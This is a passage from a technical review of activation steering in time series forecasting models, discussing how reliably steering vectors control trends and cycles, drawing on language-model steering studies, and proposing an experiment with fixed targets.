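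SteerCast depends on finding close neighbours in its database. On ETTh1, its 720-step error was 0.441 with the full database and 0.576 with only a tenth of it, compared with 0.473 for the fine-tuned model alone. On ETTh2, the same reduction raised the error from 0.745 to 1.112, compared with 1.002 without steering.

The harm was smaller in 96-step forecasts. When Do and colleagues excluded the closest 90% of stored histories, the error rose to 0.9% above the fine-tuned model's on ETTh1 and 2.3% above on ETTh2.

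The gate offers little protection here because it does not depend on the distance to the neighbours, so a poor match can receive as strong a push as a good one. RATL can fall back on the original forecast through the zero correction, or by setting the overall correction strength to zero if corrections do not help on validation data. SteerCast could add a similar fallback by reducing λ as the distance to the nearest neighbour grows.

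For Time-MoE with a fixed history, the database also took up 4.5 to 5.8 GB for each of three ETT datasets and 17.5 GB for Weather. Forecasting itself took 12% longer than with the fine-tuned model alone, compared with 60% longer for RAFT.

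## How controllable and reliable steering is

SteerCast is evaluated by forecast error, which does not show whether a user can control the forecast. Someone who steers toward a rise of 0.1 per step wants that rise on every series, without an unrequested cycle or false certainty. Testing this requires separate measurements. Most evidence on the reliability of steering comes from language models.

### Five requirements

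Let ŷ₀(t) be the forecast without steering and ŷ_λ(t) the forecast for the same history with steering strength λ. A researcher can take the difference and fit a line and a wave to it:

ŷ_λ(t) − ŷ₀(t) = mt + b + a sin(2πt/P + φ) + r(t)

The remainder r(t) is whatever the line and wave do not explain. Control then has five requirements:

- The intended effect appears. The fitted slope m or period P should be close to the target.
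- The effect grows predictably with λ. Plotting m against several values of λ shows whether a user could choose the strength in advance.
- The effect holds across inputs. The main measure is the share of series on which m has the wrong sign.
- Other properties stay the same. When the target is a slope, a and r(t) should be small compared with the added line.
- Forecast intervals stay calibrated. A 90% interval should contain the outcome 90% of the time.

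An average can hide failures on individual series. If steering adds 0.02 to the slope of 60 series and subtracts 0.01 from the slope of 40, the average effect is 0.008, even though 40% of the series moved the wrong way.

A single score can also miss distortion in a forecast. Suppose the forecast should change by (1, 2, 3, 4) over four steps but changes by (5, 0, 3, 4). The component along the expected change is exactly right, since (5 + 0 + 9 + 16)/30 = 1, but the error vector is 82% as long as the expected change. For this reason, Yang and colleagues compared the full forecast changes with the expected ones, in addition to calculating response scores for slope and frequency.

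Calibration is harder to test because a steered forecast describes a future that usually doesn't happen. Researchers can solve this by simulating series that are flat until the forecast begins and then rise at the target slope, steering the model toward that slope, and counting how often the simulated outcomes fall inside the forecast intervals.

The table shows which requirements the main steering studies tested. "By eye" means that the evidence is a plot.

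| | Intended effect | Growth with strength | Different inputs | Other properties | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiliński and colleagues | by eye | recommended range only | random seeds, ECG5000 | no | no |
| Zhou and colleagues | by eye | by eye | synthetic, weather and solar series | no | no |
| Sanyal and colleagues | by eye | by eye, using severity | six market periods | no | intervals plotted only |
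| Do and colleagues | measured as forecast error | three values of λ | ten datasets | range of hidden states only | no |

The first three studies steer toward a recognisable pattern, but none measures the slope or period of the result. So a user could not look up which λ produces a slope of 0.1, or how often that λ would fail.

### Vectors that reverse

*Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) measured steering failures on individual inputs in two language models, Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat. Each of the 40 datasets contained two-option questions about one behaviour, such as preferring a small immediate reward to a larger later one. The steering vector was the average difference between hidden states for the two answers.

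A question's steerability is the slope of a straight line fitted to the difference between the model's scores for two answers at seven values of λ from −1.5 to 1.5. The difference is the raw score for the answer that shows the behaviour minus the raw score for the other answer. If the difference is −1 at λ = −1, 0.5 at λ = 0 and 2 at λ = 1, steerability is 1.5. A negative slope means the vector pushes the model away from the behaviour.

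Steerability varied widely within every dataset. In several, the vector had the opposite of its intended effect on nearly half the questions. Part of the variation came from irrelevant details, such as whether the target answer was labelled A or B, even though the researchers had balanced the labels when they built the vectors.

Numerical series have no answer labels, but a steering vector can still pick up other irrelevant details from them. Suppose a researcher builds a trend vector for Chronos from series with positive values. In those series, rising also means moving away from zero. If the vector encodes "moving away from zero", it will make a series at −20 fall. Testing the vector on negative series as well as positive ones would expose this error.

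Tan and colleagues also changed the prompts by adding text that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Vectors that worked well on the original prompts tended to work on the changed ones too, but less well on average. They transferred best when the unsteered model behaved similarly on both sets of prompts. This is a problem for steering, because its purpose is to produce behaviour that the model would not otherwise show.

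Time series steering involves a similar shift when a researcher builds a vector from clean synthetic waves and applies it to noisy real data. Its effect could be smaller or larger than in language models. A forecast has a continuous scale, so weak steering can still move it slightly in the right direction, whereas a language model's answer may not change at all. But Tan and colleagues found their reversals in continuous scores, so a continuous output does not prevent them.

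Cycles need a different definition of reversal, because a wave's amplitude cannot be negative. If the history already contains a cycle, steering counts as reversed when it weakens that cycle. For a flat history, a better measure is the share of forecasts that gain a wave with the right period.

### Predicting reliability from hidden states

Some of these failures can be predicted before steering the model. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) studied 36 datasets of the same kind with Llama-2-7b-Chat, using 250 pairs of examples to build each vector and 500 questions to test it. Steering had the opposite of the intended effect on about a third of all questions, and this share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets.

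Braun found two useful predictors. One is whether the individual pairs agree on a direction. Each pair gives a difference between two hidden states, and the steering vector is the average of these differences. Agreement is the average cosine between the differences and the vector:

| Two differences | Their average | Cosine with the average |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) and (3, −1) | (3, 0) | 0.95 |
| (1, 3) and (1, −3) | (1, 0) | 0.32 |

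All four differences have the same length, but the second pair mostly cancels out, leaving a short vector that represents neither example well. In Braun's data, individual differences were typically about twice as long as the steering vector for the most steerable datasets and more than four times as long for the least steerable.

The other predictor is how well the two classes separate along the steering direction. Braun measures this with

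d′ = |μ₁ − μ₂| / √((σ₁² + σ₂²)/2)

where μ and σ² are the mean and variance of each class after projecting the hidden states onto that direction. This is the square root of twice the LDR. An LDR of 6.75 therefore corresponds to a d′ of about 3.7, and an LDR of 0.75 to about 1.2. Datasets with a higher d′ had larger steering effects and fewer reversals.

A probe can classify series perfectly even when steering by adding the difference between class averages works poorly. For some datasets that were hard to steer, the classes overlapped along this steering direction but separated completely along a direction fitted to tell them apart. Heat maps based on trained probes, like those for MOMENT, may therefore overestimate how easy a concept is to steer.

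Both predictors take little compute for time series models, but they need sufficiently varied data. In the published settings for MOMENT, normalisation makes all plain sine waves identical, so every difference points the same way, the average cosine is 1 and the variance within each class is practically zero. These values would indicate perfect reliability without any test of how the model handles different waves.

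In Braun's experiments, adding instructions and worked examples to the prompts used to build the vectors made the differences agree more closely, but it did not make steering more reliable overall. Cleaner training examples can therefore improve this predictor without improving the steering.

With varied data, agreement should often be lower for cycles than for trends. Suppose every wave adds a shared periodicity vector p, plus a perpendicular part that follows the wave's current value. If that part is three times as long as p at a peak, the cosine between p and the full difference there is 1/√10, or about 0.32. Averaging over random phases cancels the perpendicular parts, but rising lines do not cancel in this way because they all rise. Braun's results would then suggest that a periodicity vector built from waves with random phases fails more often.

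### Leaving the model's normal range

Adding a large steering vector can push hidden states outside the range that the later layers were trained on. This failure is harder to notice in a forecast than in text. A language model pushed too far often writes garbled sentences, but a forecasting model always outputs numbers, and these could form a smooth, plausible curve even when the hidden state is unnatural. Researchers therefore need to check the hidden states as well as the plots.

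*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) tested whether successful steering recreates a state that the model reaches naturally. The models Qwen and Llama had different tasks. Qwen had to put present-tense verbs into the past tense, and Llama had to translate English into Spanish. Each prompt contained worked examples, but a shuffled version gave them the wrong answers so that the model could not infer the task from them.

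The next experiment tested whether edits could restore the right behaviour on shuffled prompts. The reference edit replaced the hidden state at the last token with the one from the correct prompt, at the chosen layer and every later layer. The table shows how much of the reference edit's improvement each other edit achieved on 64 new prompts per model.

| Edit at one layer | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
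| Replace the state with the natural one | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Add the steering vector at full strength | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Add it at the size of the natural change | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Add a random vector of the same length as the full vector | 0.175 | about zero or negative |

The steering vector was 77 times as long as the typical natural change in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. Steering worked without recreating the natural state at that layer. The experiment covers one task per model, chosen because steering worked well on those tasks, so it does not show how common this is.

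In published steering of time series models, the addition at each layer is much closer to the natural scale. It is one natural class difference in MOMENT and a tenth of one in Chronos. If these additions built up in full over 24 layers, they would total 24 natural class differences in MOMENT, close to the ratio in Llama, and 2.4 in Chronos. Measuring the displacement after the last layer would show whether steering moves MOMENT that far from its normal states.

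Shih and colleagues changed only the last token at one layer, whereas Wiliński and colleagues changed every token at every layer. Replacing a single natural state could fail in language models because the task information is in other tokens, but steering every token of MOMENT can recreate the model's whole state for another series.

In Qwen, three other vectors scaled to the same length as the steering vector scored higher than it did, between 0.612 and 0.665. Two followed the natural change from shuffled to correct prompts, and the third was a steering vector for another task. A random vector did much worse. A random vector alone is therefore too easy a control, and steering experiments on time series should also include vectors for other concepts. For example, if a vector for higher volatility produces the same upward slope as the trend vector, the slope is not specific to the trend vector.

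*A Unified Scaling Law for Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) describes a steering experiment with matched controls in newer forecasting models. The experiment averages the difference between hidden states for long and short histories from the same process, then adds the result to the states for a new short history. The edit covers the last three tokens after the sixth block in TimesFM 2.5, and the six tokens for the last 96 observations in Chronos-2. The controls use the same number of source series, strength and location. This design is better than comparing a steered forecast only with an unsteered one.

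### Testing whether the model uses the new value

Shih and colleagues also show that an edit can change what a model computes. They trained language models to keep track of a hidden value while applying a series of moves, then changed that value inside the model without changing the visible text. In two versions of the task, the main model applied the next move to the new value in 80% and 91% of cases, compared with about 2% for random edits of the same kind. When they changed the next move, the answer changed accordingly, so the edit had not simply inserted a fixed answer.

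A cycle allows a similar test. Suppose a history has a 40-step cycle and its last peak came 10 steps before the forecast starts. The next peak should come 30 steps into the forecast. If steering changes the period to 60, it should come at step 50 instead:

| Last peak in the history | Next peak, period 40 | Next peak, period 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 steps before the forecast | step 30 | step 50 |
| 20 steps before the forecast | step 20 | step 40 |

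One way to test whether a steering vector changes the period a model uses is to apply it to two histories whose last peaks fall at different times. A model that uses the new period must combine it with the position of the last peak, so its forecast peaks should shift with the history. A vector that only adds a stored wave would put the added peaks in the same place for both histories. This test is stricter than asking for a cycle on a flat series, where the model has no cycle to continue.

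### Predicting side effects

Even a vector with a reliable effect can change things that the user wanted to keep. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* tests whether these side effects can be predicted for individual features in four language models. The study added each of 300 features per model to the hidden states for a range of texts and measured the feature's stability and collateral. Stability is high if the feature changes the output in the same direction each time. Collateral is the number of other features that change noticeably, relative to the size of the effect on the output.

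The predictions used information available without steering, such as how closely a feature's direction resembles those of other features and how strongly it acts on the output scores directly. These predictions ranked features better than how often or how strongly each feature was active. The next step was to compare features with good and bad predictions on new texts:

| Model | Stability: good, bad | Collateral: good, bad | Clear improvement |
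|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-small | 0.610, 0.538 | 3.486, 4.010 | both |
| Pythia-70M | 0.879, 0.803 | 0.682, 0.707 | stability |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.220, 0.212 | 0.209, 0.281 | collateral |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.174, 0.214 | 0.433, 0.450 | collateral |

Screening helped in every model, but how it helped and which predictor was best differed between models. A rule that works for Chronos features may therefore fail for MOMENT.

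Part of steering is easier to apply to time series. In MOMENT's last layer, a researcher can pass a feature's direction through the output head to see which shape it adds to each patch before running any forecasts. For features in earlier layers, this is only a rough guide because later layers can change the result.

The stability measure would need adjusting for cycles. A trend feature should add a similar line to every series, so its effects should point in the same direction. A good periodicity feature should add a wave that matches the phase of each history. If two histories are a quarter of a cycle apart, the ideal added waves have a cosine similarity of zero over full cycles. The feature would then score as unstable because it adapts correctly. Comparing amplitude and period, and scoring phase separately, would avoid this error.

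### Steering that depends on the input

A fixed vector makes the same change to every hidden state, which may be one reason for the failures on individual inputs. Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Steering Vector*, replace it with a small trained network that calculates a different change for each state. Their method, FLAS, takes several steps:

h_(k+1) = h_k + (T/N) v(h_k, t_k, c)

Here v is the network's output, c is a written description of the concept, N is the number of steps, T sets the total strength, and t_k = kT/N is the time at step k. The network takes the updated hidden state as input after each step, so it can change direction or take smaller steps. If v is constant, the formula reduces to ordinary steering with λ = T.

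Jin and colleagues tested FLAS on AxBench, a benchmark in which a language model scores steered text for the intended concept, instruction following and fluency, with a combined score from 0 to 2. For concepts that did not appear in training, FLAS scored 1.015 on the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, compared with 0.762 for asking for the concept in the prompt. On the 9-billion-parameter version, FLAS scored 1.113 and prompting scored 1.091. When FLAS used one step instead of three, its score on the smaller model fell to 0.837.

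FLAS also tolerated a wider range of strengths. Jin and colleagues trained it with strengths (T) between 0.5 and 2, and it remained effective up to 4. Three other steering methods collapsed on the larger model as their strength increased.

Forecasting would suit this kind of training because a program can generate any number of series with an exact target slope, and numerical error can replace a language model's judgement. An input-dependent method could also match the phase of a new cycle to that of the history, which a fixed matrix cannot do by itself.

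The main drawback of adding a network is that steering is no longer simple. For the smaller Gemma model, the added network has 97.6 million trainable parameters, nearly as many as Toto 1.0. A network that large could learn to add a line or wave to the forecast without using the model's own concepts. Users who only want control might not mind, but they would have little reason to prefer the network to adding the line or wave themselves.

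In AxBench, prompting scored 0.731 on the smaller Gemma model for concepts that appeared in training, while steering with a difference of class means scored 0.178. Time series models usually take no written prompts, but users can still change their inputs, which may be a better way to control them than steering.

### Changing the forecast or the history

Adding a line or a sine wave to the forecast gives the user exact control over the size and shape of the added pattern. For a probabilistic forecast, the user adds the same pattern to every sampled path. This leaves the width of the prediction intervals unchanged, which is right only if the user is certain about the pattern.

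Uncertainty is easy to include. The user can draw a different slope for each path from a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation τ. If the original forecast has a standard deviation of σ at step t, the new one is

√(σ² + τ²t²)

With σ = 1 and τ = 0.02, the standard deviation at step 50 rises from 1 to about 1.41. A steering vector might also widen the intervals, but nobody has shown that it would widen them by the right amount.

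*CTRL* (2026) describes a system that changes the output by splitting a forecast into trend, seasonal and remaining parts and using language-model agents to set corrections for them. A scale setting changes the size of a part, and a bias setting corrects the level of the trend. Applied in full, a seasonal scale of 1.2 would raise a 10-unit seasonal swing to 12 units. These settings are easier to interpret than a steering vector of 1,024 numbers.

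When a user edits the history, the model still determines how the pattern continues. A user can introduce a slope m into the history by adding m(t − T) to each past value, where T is the time of the last observation. The added line is zero at T, so the last value stays the same.

This method works only if the model responds correctly to slopes. In Yang and colleagues' tests, Chronos-2 nearly did, but Timer-XL did not. The edit can also affect more than the trend. In a flat 512-step series at level 100, adding a slope of 0.1 while keeping the last value fixed lowers the first value by 51 and the average by about 26. The original version of Chronos divides by that average, so the scaled last value would rise from 1 to about 1.34 and the scaled first value would fall from 1 to about 0.66.

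Yang and colleagues' hidden-state edits, calculated separately for each input, were more accurate, but calculating them requires knowing the desired change in the forecast. A user who already knows that change can add it directly to the output. The edits therefore show that steering can produce a chosen change, but not that it is the easiest way to do so.

### Supplying trends and seasons as inputs

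Some newer models accept covariates, additional series that may help predict the target series. For example, a shop could supply the dates of past and planned promotions. This works best when the history shows how the covariate affects the target. If the shop has never run a promotion, the model has no example to learn from.

Jing, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting with Factor-Augmented Time Series Foundation Models*, extend this idea to trends and seasons. They first fit a dynamic factor model, a statistical model that writes each series as a weighted sum of shared patterns called factors:

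forecast for series i = w₁F₁(t) + w₂F₂(t) + …

The factors include a trend, a yearly season, a weekly season and the effects of events. The foundation model can receive these factors as covariates and forecast the series directly. Alternatively, it can forecast the residuals, which are the errors the factor model leaves, and the program then adds the factor model's forecast back.

The main test used 155 daily supply-chain series from Amazon. Four were broad totals, and the researchers had carefully tuned the factor model for these. The other 151 were more detailed. The table shows the change in mean absolute percentage error compared with Chronos-2 without covariates, for forecasts of up to 128 days.

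| | Broad series | Detailed series |
|---|---|---|
| Factor model alone | −27.9% | +72.1% |
| Chronos-2 with factors as covariates | −27.8% | −5.5% |
| Chronos-2 on residuals, with factors as covariates | −31.6% | −3.0% |

The factors help, but the trend factor is not the main reason. Chronos-2's error on the broad series fell by 22.6% when it received only the event factors as covariates, but rose by 7.6% when it received only the trend factors. The benefits also depend on the model, since supplying factors as covariates made Moirai 1.0 less accurate.

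Jing and colleagues tested control directly by imposing a new slope on the trend factor. When Chronos-2 forecast the residuals, the final forecast followed the new slope closely. When it received the factors only as covariates, the forecast rose less than requested. They show this with a single example, which isn't enough to estimate a failure rate.

The match is close in the first case because the program adds the changed factor forecast to the output, so the new slope appears unless the model's residual forecast cancels it. This is similar to adding a line by hand, except that one change can spread to many related series through explicit weights, which a steering vector lacks. If the trend of total sales rises by 10 units and two products have weights of 0.5 and 0.2, their forecasts rise by 5 and 2 units before the program adds the model's residual forecast.

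When Chronos-2 uses the factors only as covariates, it can correct a poor factor model, which explains why this version did better on the detailed series. But its forecast can also depart from what the user specified. Steering involves the same tradeoff, because a model that adapts a requested trend to the history may not produce the exact slope requested.

Using factors also requires someone to specify and fit a factor model, and a poor fit can damage the forecast. However, Jing and colleagues found that supplying factors as covariates narrowed the forecast intervals while maintaining coverage for three of the four foundation models. How to combine the two models' intervals when one forecasts the other's residuals remains an open problem.

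### Where steering could be better

Steering would be most useful if the rest of the forecast responded sensibly to the requested pattern.

For example, a series at level 100 might have a seasonal swing of 20 units, and the user might expect the level to rise by 1 per step, reaching 164 after 64 steps. If the swing is always 20% of the level, it should grow to about 33 units. If it stayed at 20 when the level changed in the past, it should remain at 20. Adding a line to the forecast gives the right result only when the swing is fixed, and multiplying the whole forecast by a rising factor does so only when the swing is proportional to the level. A model that learned the relationship from the history could handle both cases.

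Steering could also be useful for models that ignore or misread slopes in their inputs, or for patterns that are hard to write as a formula. In each case, it would have to beat the best simple method on the same series. SteerCast compares steering with output corrections on forecast error, but no similar comparison exists for a requested trend or cycle.

### An experiment with fixed targets

Chronos-T5-Large would be a good first model, because steering already works on it and its sampled forecasts provide intervals. The experiment could use simulated histories of 512 steps and forecasts of 64 steps:

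1. Generate 1,000 noisy histories with positive and negative levels. Give some of them a cycle, with random phases. Use 500 to build the steering matrices, 100 to choose λ and 400 for the final test.
2. Set a target slope of 0.1 per step and a target period of 20 steps. The forecast then has room for three full cycles. Build one matrix for each target.
3. For each matrix, generate 100 random versions whose vectors have the same length at every layer and token. Add matrices for other concepts, scaled in the same way.
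4. Choose λ on the 100 tuning series, then keep it fixed. Allow each control to use a positive or negative sign, so that a useful direction does not fail only because it points backwards.
5. Compare steering with adding the pattern to the output, multiplying the forecast by a rising factor and editing the history.

The test would mainly measure the error in the fitted slope or period, the failure rate and the size of unrequested changes. Repeating it at five values of λ would show whether the effect grows predictably. With 400 test series, a failure rate of 5% would have a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points, small enough to distinguish it from the failure rates of a third or more in some language-model tests.

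One could test the intervals on two sets of simulated futures. In the first, the requested line or cycle would start after the history ends. In the second, the histories would include earlier changes in level that show whether the seasonal swing grows with the level, and the future would follow the same rule. The 90% intervals should contain about 90% of outcomes in both sets, and CRPS would measure the quality of the whole forecast distribution.

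To succeed convincingly, the steering matrix would have to outperform all 100 random versions and the matrices for other concepts. A matrix no better than the random ones would rank first among the 101 only about 1% of the time. To be worth using, the steering matrix would also need a lower CRPS than the simple methods on the second set of futures. If it outperformed only the random directions, its effect would be specific, but users would still get better control by changing the forecast themselves.
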